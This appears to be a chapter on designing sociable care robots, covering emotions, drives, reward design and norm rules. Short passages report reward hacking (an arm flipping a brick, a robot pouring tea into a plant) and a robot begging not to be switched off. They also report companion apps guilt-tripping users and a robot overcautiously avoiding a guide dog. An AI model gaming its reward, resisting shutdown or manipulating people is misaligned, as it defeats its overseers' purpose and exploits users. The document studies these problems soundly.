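If computing has a cost, the robot should continue only while the next second is likely to gain more than it costs. Suppose successive seconds of planning improve the tea robot's route by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 points, and each second costs 1.5 because the tea is cooling:

| Seconds of planning | Gain from the last second | Total gain | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
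| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

The robot should stop after two seconds, for a net gain of 3.

A real robot doesn't have the second column, because it can't know how much the next second of planning will improve its route until it has done the planning. It has to estimate the improvement, which also takes time. If each estimate reduces the net gain by 0.3, and the robot makes one before each of the first three seconds to learn that it should skip the third, its net gain falls by 0.9, to 2.1. A robot that always plans for two seconds without estimating keeps the full 3, provided that its trips are much alike.

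The rule also assumes that the gains from planning shrink over time. If the first second of planning gained 1 and the next gained 5, a robot that looked only one second ahead would never start planning, although two seconds would give a net gain of 3.

A designer can do some of this work in advance. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats choosing computations as a decision process whose states are beliefs and whose actions are computations. Each computation reduces the total reward, and stopping adds the value of acting on the current belief. The solution is a strategy for what to compute and when, which the agent can follow without working it out again. Researchers are also interested in this problem for language models that reason before they answer, and *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) relates its account of how such models could monitor their reasoning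 to resource-rational analysis.

Strategies prepared in advance work best for situations that come up often. A robot can learn from a thousand deliveries that planning a route for more than two seconds is seldom worth it. It has no such record for a delivery in which a visitor starts crying halfway through, and if it treats this as an ordinary trip, it will stop computing after two seconds as usual.

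### Is sociality one more term?

A designer might hope to make a rational robot sociable by adding a term to its utility function:

U = U(practical results) + w × U(social results)

*From Autistic to Social Agents* (Dignum, Hofstede and Prada, 2014) argues against this way of building agents. It mainly criticizes the *BDI* architecture, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, desires, and intentions that it plans to carry out. Researchers had usually made such agents social by adding modules for communication or norms. According to the paper, people are instead social "at the base", and this affects all their reasoning and motivation.

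Consider a reviewer who has to deliver a conference review by 25 November. If reviewers weighed advantages against disadvantages, many should be late, because a review takes a lot of work and the punishment for lateness is minimal. But reviewers mostly follow the norm of delivering on time, because it is a norm, others follow it, and they want to be respectable committee members. They also accept some excuses for lateness, such as a partner's stay in hospital, but usually not a party.

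The usual reply is that a utility function can include respectability. Suppose doing the work lowers the reviewer's utility by 5, and being punished for lateness lowers it by 1. If nothing else counts, the reviewer should be late. If lateness also loses the reviewer respect worth 6, being late lowers utility by 7 in total, and the reviewer should deliver on time. When the reviewer's partner is in hospital, nobody thinks less of the reviewer for being late, so lateness again lowers utility by only 1.

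Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem generalizes this reply. If an agent can rank all the options, its rankings don't go in circles, and they meet two further conditions on how they treat probabilities, then there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the options in the same order. A consistently considerate robot therefore has a utility function, whether or not its designer wrote one.

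But the theorem starts from preferences, so a designer who doesn't know what a considerate robot would prefer can't use it to find the numbers. The theorem may not apply to the resident's preferences either. If she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, no three numbers can represent her preferences. Lieder and Griffiths review experiments in which people's choices systematically violated expected utility theory.

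It is also a stronger claim that sociality is a separate *term*. Suppose the resident would be embarrassed to drink tea while her visitor has none, and her utilities are:

| | Visitor has tea | Visitor has no tea |
|---|---|---|
| Resident has tea | 10 | 3 |
| Resident has no tea | 6 | 5 |

Her own cup adds 4 if the visitor has one and subtracts 2 if he hasn't, so no fixed value for "tea within her reach" fits both cases. The designer can still reproduce the table by starting from 5, adding 4 for her cup and 1 for his, and subtracting 6 if she has to drink alone. But whether to subtract the 6 depends on both cups, so the designer can't finish a practical tea robot first and add manners later. Scoring 20 yes-or-no facts about the lounge separately takes 20 numbers, but if any combination of facts might matter, the designer needs a number for each of 2²⁰ situations, or about a million.

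This supports one of Dignum and colleagues' main claims, that every action has both practical and social effects and that an agent must account for both. Their claim that people are fundamentally social has less support. It is based on psychological theory, especially David McClelland's list of four human motives (achievement, power, affiliation and avoidance), and their paper is a proposal without experiments or a working system. The proposal also does not conflict with the theorem, because a robot can behave as if it were maximising a utility function without calculating one. Russell and Subramanian likewise treat the utility function as the designer's measure of success, which the program need not contain.

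Dignum and colleagues suggest that an agent should mostly rely on habits and norms. In their example, someone at work who gets hungry around 12:30 goes to the canteen without much thought, partly because everyone else does. Relying on habits and norms is also a reasonable way to be rational when a robot has little time to compute. A rule like "serve both or neither" would let the tea robot skip the table of utilities. Dignum and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still needs a way to recognise when a situation calls for more careful thought. For example, a robot with only the rule would leave the resident without tea because her visitor had said he wasn't thirsty.

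## What do emotions contribute, and can a machine do without them?

An agent that relies on habits and norms needs some way of detecting when they no longer fit, such as when the visitor starts crying. People seem to rely largely on emotions for this, which interrupt one activity and give priority to another. The emotions of the people around an agent also limit what it may do, since a robot that frightens the resident while making a delivery isn't good company, however well it makes the delivery. An agent's own display of emotion changes how people treat it. A robot may be able to set priorities without feeling anything, and it can smile using a few motors, but finding out what the resident feels is probably harder.

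### Why a busy agent needs interrupts

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) started from the premise that the human nervous system works on only a few things at a time but has to serve many needs. One solution is to queue them, so that the agent finishes one goal before it starts the next. The agent counts a goal as finished when it has done well enough, run out of time or tried every method it knows. Queuing works if the needs together take up a small share of the agent's time and each goal joins the queue well before it becomes critical.

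Suppose the tea robot uses 1% of its charge each minute, is never more than 6 minutes from its charger, and may spend 20 minutes on a task. If it changes goals only between tasks, it has to add charging to its queue when its charge falls to 26%, because it may have just begun a 20-minute task. If other jobs are waiting, it has to do so earlier. A robot that can interrupt a task could wait until its charge was a little above 6%.

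Some events give no warning. If the resident slips from her chair just as the robot begins a 20-minute job, a queue would leave her on the floor for 20 minutes. Simon therefore added an interrupt system, which must check for urgent conditions almost continuously while the current job runs and be able to set that job aside, either for later or for good. He identified this mechanism with emotion and listed three sources of interruption in people: sudden events in the surroundings, bodily needs such as hunger, and memories that arouse something like anxiety.

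The theory also explains why dealing with people is so emotional. Interrupts matter most where things change quickly and unpredictably, and for most people, other people are the least predictable part of their surroundings. Simon thought that learning can make interrupts both more and less common. As people grow up, they learn more signs that should make them stop what they are doing, such as a change in a listener's face. But they also learn to predict others, so an experienced salesman finds customers less stressful. Practice can also remove the need for an interrupt. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled cyclist can talk and watch the road at the same time.

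Interrupts can also get in the way of useful work. Simon noted that a persistent, intense stimulus can keep interrupting the response it triggered. Even mild interruptions add up. If the tea robot's microphone flags 20 sounds an hour, and each takes a minute to check and another minute to get back to work, the robot loses 40 minutes of every hour. With a higher threshold, it might check only three sounds and lose six minutes, but it could miss a quiet call for help. The right threshold, like the priorities in QRIO's intentional bus, depends on what people want from the robot.

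Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place Simon's theory among "conflict theories", in which emotions are disturbances that accompany interruptions and discrepancies among goals. Simon was interested in how one set of goals replaces another, and he largely ignored bodily arousal and feelings. His argument therefore establishes only that an agent with many goals needs a way to interrupt one set of goals for another. Ordinary computers do a simple version of this whenever someone presses a key.

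### Emotions and what is relevant

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa gave emotions a role at an earlier stage, when an agent selects which facts to consider. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), he argued that reasoning alone can't settle this selection, a problem that is the philosophers' version of the frame problem. Emotions settle it for a while by making some things stand out and some conclusions easier to reach. A carer who is worried about a resident's breathing attends to every breath and may not hear the television, so she doesn't have to decide whether it is relevant.

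But something has to trigger the worry. When a car horn sounds outside and the visitor has ordered a taxi, the robot must connect the two before any sense of hurry can direct its attention to his coat. De Sousa's account therefore explains how an agent keeps its attention on something relevant better than it explains how the agent found it. Evolution and experience may supply many of the triggers, such as sudden loud noises, but neither would have prepared a robot to connect this horn with the visitor's taxi. Emotions can also pick out the wrong facts, as when a jealous person treats innocent details as evidence.

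### Damasio's somatic markers

The neurologist Antonio Damasio developed a related idea from studying patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were impaired and they made poor decisions in daily life. According to his *somatic marker hypothesis*, healthy people make better decisions because they have learned to associate emotional reactions with the likely outcomes of their choices. They need not be conscious of these reactions, or markers. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) compares a negative marker to an alarm bell and a positive one to "a beacon of incentive".

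The body doesn't have to react each time. *Unconscious knowledge* describes the "as-if body loop", in which a familiar kind of situation triggers the learned disposition and the brain bypasses the body. If markers usually work this way, a machine might need only the stored association.

Such an association could save a robot a lot of time. If the tea robot has 50 possible actions and takes 0.2 seconds to simulate each, it needs 10 seconds to compare them all. Markers that immediately ruled out 45 would cut this to 1 second. SayCan's value function has a similar role, although it doesn't estimate whether anyone will like the result. A mistaken marker can also rule out the best action before the robot has considered it.

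### The Iowa gambling task

The best-known evidence for somatic markers comes from a card game. Players receive $2,000 in play money and choose cards one at a time from four decks. Every card wins something, and some also carry a loss. The game ends after 100 cards, but nobody tells the players this in advance. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, set out the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck:

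| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250, on the ninth card | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250, on the tenth card | +$250 |

In the original experiment, reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), researchers measured the electrical conductance of players' skin, which rises with sweating and so with emotional arousal. They also stopped the game at intervals to ask what players knew about it. Healthy players began to favour the good decks, C and D, before they could say which strategy was best. They also began to sweat slightly more in the seconds before choosing from a bad deck. Patients with prefrontal damage never developed this response and kept choosing badly, even though some eventually knew which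 decks were bad.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions had missed much of what players knew. The original team had asked them to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often leave out tentative ideas when they answer questions as broad as these. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, after the first 20 cards and then after every 10. It asked them to rate each deck, to estimate its average result, and to name the one deck they would choose if they had to keep to it. It also asked for the usual win, the number of losses in ten cards and the average size of a loss. From these answers, the researchers could calculate a result for each deck themselves. For a player who had understood deck B, it would be

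100 − (1/10) × 1,250 = −$25 per card

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. After eight cards from deck B, a player has won $100 every time and has no reason to avoid the deck. The ninth card brings a loss of $1,250 along with the usual $100, so the average falls to (900 − 1,250)/9, or about −$39 per card. They therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average in that player's experience so far.

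At every interruption, most players could identify one of their two best decks, and they did so more reliably than they chose one. Nearly everyone who chose well also gave figures that would have justified the choice. Of the few exceptions, one seemed to be playing at random, and another had explained in words what her figures didn't show. Maia and McClelland claimed that unconscious influences aren't needed to explain how healthy people play this game, not that they had ruled them out.

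The skin measurements are ambiguous too. The bad decks in the original game also had the most variable results, so players may have been sweating because of the uncertainty. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks had more variable results. Players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still preferred them.

Another possible explanation for the patients' behaviour is that they have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. Fellows and Farah tested this by shuffling the decks so that A and B no longer looked good at the start. Patients with the same kind of damage then played about as well as healthy people.

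Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis concerns an emotional signal that helps people act well whatever they know, so it had never depended on players being ignorant. They argued that people need some stop signal to abandon a choice that used to pay, and that this signal may itself be a somatic marker. They also asked why patients who knew which decks were bad showed no skin response, if such knowledge causes the response. Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the patients' brain damage could stop their knowledge from affecting either their behaviour or their bodily reactions.

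Chiu and colleagues reanalysed the 2004 data and found support for neither side. Players given the original questions took an average of 27 cards from deck B and only 14 from deck A, though both decks lose the same amount in the long run. Players given the detailed questionnaire took 22 from B and 14.5 from A. Chiu and colleagues conclude that people are drawn to frequent wins and have little foresight, whether emotional or reasoned. That may be too harsh, since both groups took more than half their cards from the good decks, and the totals include the early cards, when B had paid best.

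Researchers still disagree about the hypothesis as a whole. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports that defenders of the hypothesis consider none of the criticisms fatal and think other kinds of data support it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects it, citing "rather overwhelming evidence" against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions.

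The most useful finding for a robot's designer may be that a patient can know which deck is bad and still choose it. Whatever the explanation, knowledge alone didn't control behaviour. Robots without emotions can have a comparable fault, like those that encoded the word "milk" and still went for the ketchup. A designer has to make sure that what a system represents affects what it does, whether through emotion or some other mechanism.

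### Reward as a return to balance

Emotional theories of priority leave open how urgent each need should be. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, answer this with a formula. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar close to their *set points*, or ideal values. If hᵢ is the present value of variable i and hᵢ* its set point, the agent's *drive* is

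D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

With m = n = 2, this is the ordinary straight-line distance from the ideal state. If an outcome changes the variables by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the tea robot has one variable for its battery and another for company, with deficits of 6 and 8. Its drive is √(6² + 8²) = 10. It can charge or visit someone, and either action removes 6 from the deficit concerned:

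- Charging: 10 − √(0² + 8²) = 2
- Visiting: 10 − √(6² + 2²) ≈ 3.7

The robot should visit. If the battery deficit grows to 16, the drive is √(16² + 8²) ≈ 17.9, and the rewards change:

- Charging: 17.9 − √(10² + 8²) ≈ 5.1
- Visiting: 17.9 − √(16² + 2²) ≈ 1.8

Now it should charge. Its need for company hasn't changed, but the reward for satisfying it has halved. With no battery deficit, the reward for the visit would have been 6. Keramati and Gutkin point to the same pattern in animals, in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The robot's priorities shift with its condition, so nobody has to reset them as the battery runs down.

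With m = n = 2 and only one need, reducing a deficit by 6 units gives a reward of 6 whether the deficit was 8 or 80, but food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Keramati and Gutkin therefore favour n greater than m, with both above 1. This choice also makes the agent avoid risks, because one large deviation counts for more than several small ones.

They also prove that an agent that maximises this reward keeps its variables as close as possible to their set points, provided that it discounts the future. In separate time steps, with a discount factor γ below 1, the reason fits on one line:

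Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The left side is the total discounted reward. The robot can't change its starting drive D₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing later drives. Without discounting, the path the drive takes to its final level doesn't affect the total. A robot that lets its drive rise from 10 to 30 before bringing it down to 0 earns −20 + 30 = 10, the same as one that goes straight to 0. With γ = 0.9, the detour earns only −20 + 0.9 × 30 = 7.

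Agents of this kind can learn to act before a deficit appears. In one experiment, animals received a signal each day just before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin modeled this experiment, and their simulated agent learned the same response. A tea robot could learn to charge before the long Sunday visits.

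The model also shows how such an agent can go wrong. An animal estimates the benefit of a meal from its taste, because digestion is too slow to guide its choices. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to press a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. These estimates can mislead, as when an animal works for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin also simulated very tasty food by adding a bonus to the reward that didn't depend on need, and their agents kept eating beyond the set point. Similarly, a robot that used smiles to estimate how much company it was getting, with a bonus for each smile, might keep visiting people who were tired of it.

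Another problem is that the company variable in the example measures the robot's own deficit. Once that reaches zero, further company moves the robot away from its set point and earns a negative reward, so the robot leaves even if the resident is halfway through a story. The designer could make the variable represent the resident's need for company instead, which would make it a mission rather than one of the robot's needs, but no sensor measures her need.

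Learning from experience is also riskier for a robot than for the simulated agents, because a robot that runs out of power in a corridor can't undo its mistake. A simulated agent could always step back, and each step changed the variable by only one unit. In one test, 100,000 agents began 30 units from the set point, and none strayed further than 61 units in 1,500 steps.

### Robots with drives

The best-known robot built this way is Kismet, a head with movable eyes, ears, eyebrows and lips that Cynthia Breazeal developed at MIT in the late 1990s. Kismet had drives for social contact, stimulation and rest, each with a comfortable range between too little and too much. When nobody was near, Kismet looked sad and searched for faces. When someone came too close or shook a toy too fast, it drew back with a look of fear or disgust. People tended to respond by coming nearer or backing off, which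 helped return the drive to its range.

Breazeal tested whether people could match Kismet's expressions to the names of emotions, and they did so well above chance. She also tested whether Kismet could distinguish praise, prohibition, soothing and bids for attention by tone of voice. These tests measured communication, but they didn't show that a robot head with drives is better company than one programmed to make the same faces at the same people.

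Matthew Lewis and Lola Cañamero, in *Hedonic Quality or Reward?* (2016), gave a small mobile robot needs that it had to satisfy to "survive", and varied whether it also had a signal for pleasure. Even pleasure unrelated to any need helped the robot manage its needs in some environments. So whether a bonus like the one that made Keramati and Gutkin's agents overeat is harmful depends on what the surroundings offer. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward with larger neural networks to model how animals feed over long periods.

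Engineers also use drives without mentioning emotion. The drives in Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues' apple missions are distances from a set point too, but the set point is on a table instead of inside the robot.

### Does a machine need something to lose?

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue that today's robots lack feelings partly because nothing is at stake for them. They propose building robots from soft, sensor-filled materials that can be damaged in many ways and to different degrees, and making each robot responsible for keeping itself in working order. They think such a robot would have something like feelings because its internal signals would concern its own survival. They expect this to make its behaviour more flexible and its actions meaningful to the robot itself.

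One can reply that setting priorities doesn't require feeling. Simon's interrupts and Keramati and Gutkin's drives are computations defined without reference to what anything feels like. An ordinary robot already has battery charge to lose, and a threshold at 6% is enough to protect it.

Man and Damasio answer that a designer can set thresholds only for dangers someone has thought of, whereas a sensitive body might signal a new kind of harm. This argument doesn't depend on feelings. Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of it in *Need Is All You Need* (2022). They built a neural network to classify pictures of digits or clothes. Its classifications could raise or lower its own learning rate, so a mistake could damage its ability to learn. When the researchers kept changing which label belonged to which picture, this vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage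 was largest when the changes were most frequent.

The result shows that vulnerability doesn't have to be a handicap, but not that a machine needs it, because an engineer could adjust a learning rate without putting anything at risk. The experiment also had no way to measure feeling.

A more practical difficulty for a care robot is that a vulnerable body gives it information only about harm to itself. If hot tea spills on the resident, the robot's own tissues are unharmed, so a robot that learned only from its own damage might learn to avoid the splash but not to protect the resident. The more its own needs count, the more often it will also leave a visit to attend to them, as the robot with a battery deficit of 16 does.

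### Reading what people feel

The resident's emotions limit what counts as good company, whether or not the robot has anything like emotions itself. The robot therefore needs to estimate what the resident is feeling, and many systems do this from a face or a voice. The robot has to detect an expression, infer an emotion from it, work out what the emotion is about, and choose a response. The cause matters because someone crying over bad news needs a different response from someone crying with laughter at a joke.

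Facial expressions are less reliable signs of emotion than they seem. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the research on faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. A robot that relied only on scowls to detect anger would therefore miss most of it and sometimes detect it in people who weren't angry.

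Errors also change with the setting. Suppose the resident is upset on 10% of the robot's visits, and its software detects distress on 80% of those occasions. In the lounge, it also reports distress on 10% of the visits when she is fine. The chance that she is upset when the robot reports it is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%

The home then sends the same robot to her physiotherapy sessions. She grimaces with effort there, which raises the rate of false reports to 40%. When the robot reports that she is upset, the chance that she really is upset is now 18%. The software still detects real distress as well as before, so a test that included only upset people would show no difference.

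Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites the systems' limited reliability and the way expressions vary between cultures and situations, and even within one person. The Act doesn't count pain and tiredness as emotions, and a system may detect a smile if it doesn't infer happiness from it. A care home is a workplace as well as a home, so a tea robot that inferred emotions from every face in the lounge might be more likely to break the law by analysing the carers than by analysing the resident.

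Even a correct label is useful only if the robot responds well. *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of this with preschool children who were learning Spanish words on a tablet alongside a robot companion. One version of the robot used each child's facial expressions to learn which of its reactions worked well. Over about two months, children with this robot came to show more positive expressions than those with a robot that didn't adapt. But the robot's reward also came from software that read the children's faces, so it was trained on much the same measure that the researchers used to judge it. More smiles are a good sign in a lesson, but a care home resident may smile to be polite.

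The robot could often avoid the inference by asking, "Shall I come back later?" The question takes two seconds and works whether she is upset, tired or in the middle of a joke. But it interrupts her, and a resident who dislikes causing trouble will say she is fine.

### What a robot's smile tells people

Displayed emotion can be useful even if people know a program produces it. In *Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models* (2023), Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose a robot's facial expression at each turn of a conversation. Forty-seven people played a card-sorting game with the robot under three conditions: its expressions fitted the conversation, didn't fit it, or were absent. The players found the robot more humanlike and more appropriate when its expressions fitted, and they also did better at the game. The expressions may have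 shown them how they were doing, much as Kismet's drawing back showed people that they were too close.

Displays can also work against the people who see them. Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to switch off a small humanoid after a conversation. The robot begged 43 of them not to, and 13 of those left it on. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of companion apps. In roughly two out of five, the app replied with something like an appeal to guilt or a hint of news that the user would miss. In controlled experiments, such replies increased activity in the chat after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger drove the increase, not enjoyment. A robot that can stand in the doorway looking sad may have even more influence than these chat programs.

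The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to such displays even when they make people happy. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), he argues that owners must be deluded about what a robot pet is to benefit much from it, and that there is something wrong with designing robots to create that delusion. Defenders can point out that people enjoy novels and puppets without being deceived. That reply is reasonable for a visitor who understands how the robot works, but much weaker for a resident with severe dementia, who may be unable to remember that it is a machine and may also be among those it comforts most.

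John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), distinguishes two ways a robot's appearance might mislead people. The robot may seem to have an inner state that it lacks, such as affection, or it may hide an ability that it has, such as recording on camera after it has turned its face away. Danaher considers hiding an ability much worse. He doubts that apparent affection is always deception, since people also judge one another's feelings by behaviour.

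We can identify some false displays of emotion without settling what feelings are. If the tea robot droops its head when its battery is low, it gives the resident accurate information, because the low charge will make it leave soon. If it droops when she says goodnight, but no variable in its program changes when she goes, the display doesn't reflect anything that affects what the robot will do. An engineer could check this in the code, but the resident can see only the drooping head.

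## Can rewards, rules or human correction supply what the purpose leaves out?

A request to be good company leaves out most of the things the resident would mind. She wouldn't want the robot to put down a cup while she is speaking, or to bring tea for her and none for her visitor, but people rarely mention such things when they hand over a robot. Designers can build these preferences into the score that the robot maximises, write them down as rules, or let people correct the robot while it works. All three approaches need somebody to supply the missing information, and they differ mainly in when that happens.

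### A brick turned upside down

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. One of the rewards they tried depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the arm learned to raise that face by turning the brick over.

A brick's bottom face is about one brick's height above the table whether the brick sits on another brick or lies upside down on the table. The reward was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted, and it was the same whether the brick was stacked or flipped. Flipping was easier, so training produced it first.

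A tea robot could go wrong in the same way. If its designer rewards it for an empty cup, as a sign that the resident has drunk her tea, the robot can earn the reward by pouring the tea into a plant. The designer can add a penalty for this, but only after anticipating it or discovering that the robot has done it.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than as the definition. A designer writes a reward with certain settings in mind and checks that it works there, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those settings but poor evidence elsewhere.

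Let w̃ be the written reward, w a candidate for the true one, and M̃ the setting that the designer had in mind. The method assumes that the designer is *noisily rational*, which means more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces in M̃:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V(w̃, w, M̃))

V is the score, by the true reward w, of what a robot maximising w̃ would do in M̃. The number β measures how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 the designer picks rewards at random, and a very large β means hardly any mistakes. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

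P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) × P(w)

Suppose the designer tested the tea robot in a lounge with a pale rug, and wrote a reward that doesn't mention rugs, so the robot drives straight across. Delivering tea scores 10 points and going round the rug loses 1. At first, the robot thinks it equally likely that wheel marks don't matter or that they lose 5 points. If marks don't matter, the robot scores 10 with the written reward and would have scored 9 with a reward that included a rug penalty. If marks lose 5 points, it scores 5 with the written reward and would still have scored 9 with the penalty. With β = 1, the probability that the designer would leave out the penalty is 73% in the first case and 2% in the second. The robot can therefore be 98% sure that marks don't matter.

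But the designer always tested with the resident alone. The written reward would have done equally well in those tests whether the true penalty for interrupting was zero or 20, so the robot learns nothing about interruptions and its belief stays at 50%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan cautiously, by choosing the path with the best worst-case result across the plausible true rewards. A tea robot that planned this way would wait for a pause.

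The original experiments used a small simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer's map had grass, dirt paths and a target, but no lava, and the robot then had to cross a map with lava in it. A robot that took the written reward literally drove through the lava, while one that reasoned about the designer mostly went around it. The method also helped when two indicators of the target always agreed in the designer's map but later disagreed. The robot arm example involved a similar mismatch, since a brick's bottom face could be high without the brick being stacked.

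The result depends heavily on the assumption about the designer. Suppose the tea robot's reward came from a parcel robot and nobody looked at the rug. A more suitable β might then be 0.1, which would make the robot only 57% sure that marks don't matter. If it still uses β = 1, it treats an oversight as a considered decision. The robot also has to know which settings the designer had in mind. If it wrongly assumes that the designer tested it on people in conversation, it will conclude from the missing penalty that interrupting is fine. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies a similar error, in which a robot is mistaken about which options a person was choosing from.

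A robot that plans for the worst can also be too cautious. A visitor's guide dog is as new to it as lava was in the grid, so it may refuse to enter the lounge while the dog is there. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each test setting. The robot then infers one reward that explains them all. People found this quicker and easier than writing one reward for all the settings, but they still had to think of the settings.

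### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can now write reward functions as code. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a task description and a simulator's source code. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, a program trained a robot policy with each, and GPT-4 revised the best one using the training results. After several rounds, its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

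To find the best candidate reward, Eureka needed a separate measure of success that people supplied, such as how far a simulated robot had run. It therefore shows that a model can find a reward that is easy to learn from when someone can already score the result, but we lack such a score for whether a robot is good company.

In *Leveraging LLMs for Reward Function Design in Reinforcement Learning Control Tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tried to do without such a measure by having language models work out from a text description how to evaluate the candidates. Results varied widely and the average candidate failed, so the method requires generating many candidates and keeping the best. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues' 2026 system asks the user questions first, but ambiguous descriptions still led to invalid formulas.

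Inverse reward design is also harder to apply to these rewards. A person who leaves out a rug penalty after standing in the lounge has probably seen the rug, but a language model may leave out the penalty because nobody mentioned a rug in the prompt.

### One rule about tea

Rules let people state what they would object to without putting a number on it. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for deriving rules from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. One starts with a broad principle such as respect for privacy, finds out which of the robot's abilities it affects, and drafts a rule. One then looks for situations where following the rule would be wrong and adds an exception for each. In the paper's example, a care robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is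 undressed, in which case it explains why it won't.

For the tea robot, the draft might be "When it is four o'clock, put tea within the resident's reach within five minutes." Going through the kinds of norm gives these exceptions:

- social: unless she is talking, in which case wait for a pause
- legal: unless her care plan requires thickened drinks and this tea is thin, in which case take it away and tell a carer
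- ethical: unless she has said she doesn't want any, in which case leave her alone
- empathetic: unless someone is crying, in which case come back later
- cultural: unless a guest has no cup, in which case serve the guest first

Some exceptions need exceptions of their own. The resident shouldn't go without tea just because a guest who declined it has no cup. The legal exception also has to override the social one, because if the resident is talking and the tea is thin, the robot must not wait for a pause and then serve it. Five yes-or-no conditions already give 32 combinations to consider.

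A computer can check some of this. *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) presents a small language for such rules, with words like "when", "then", "within" and "unless", and a tool that finds conflicts and redundant rules. Suppose a carer adds a second rule, that the robot must never approach people in conversation before they pause, while the first rule still has its five-minute limit and no exceptions. If the visitor talks without a break until ten past four, the robot cannot satisfy both rules. The tool can report this conflict before the robot goes to the lounge.

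The checker can't decide which rule should give way, and it doesn't test whether the robot can recognise a pause. It treats "someone is crying" only as a symbol. The robot needs a camera or microphone to find out whether someone is crying, and it may mistake laughter for sobs. The method is good at making people discuss the danger of the thin tea before somebody chokes on it.

### What to do when norms conflict

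A planner can take norms into account while it searches for a plan. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, gave each norm a weight and let the planner suspend norms temporarily when it couldn't satisfy them all, with a penalty that depends on the weights. If the tea robot's penalty is 1 for each minute of delay and 6 for an interruption, it will wait if it expects a pause within six minutes. As with the penalties in a social cost map, no single set of weights suits every visit. Ranking the norms avoids having to choose weights, but if "don't interrupt" always outranks "serve on time", a talkative visitor can delay the tea for two hours.

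The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several other systems that leave the planner unchanged and check what it proposes. Safety Chip checks proposed actions against rules about the order of events, blocks violations and prompts the planner to try again. RoboSafe runs generated checks that also take into account what the robot has just done. CORE works at a lower level, marking safety regions in the camera image and filtering the controller's commands. Checking actions could stop the robot from serving thin tea, but stopping it from swinging the cup over her lap would require checking its motion.

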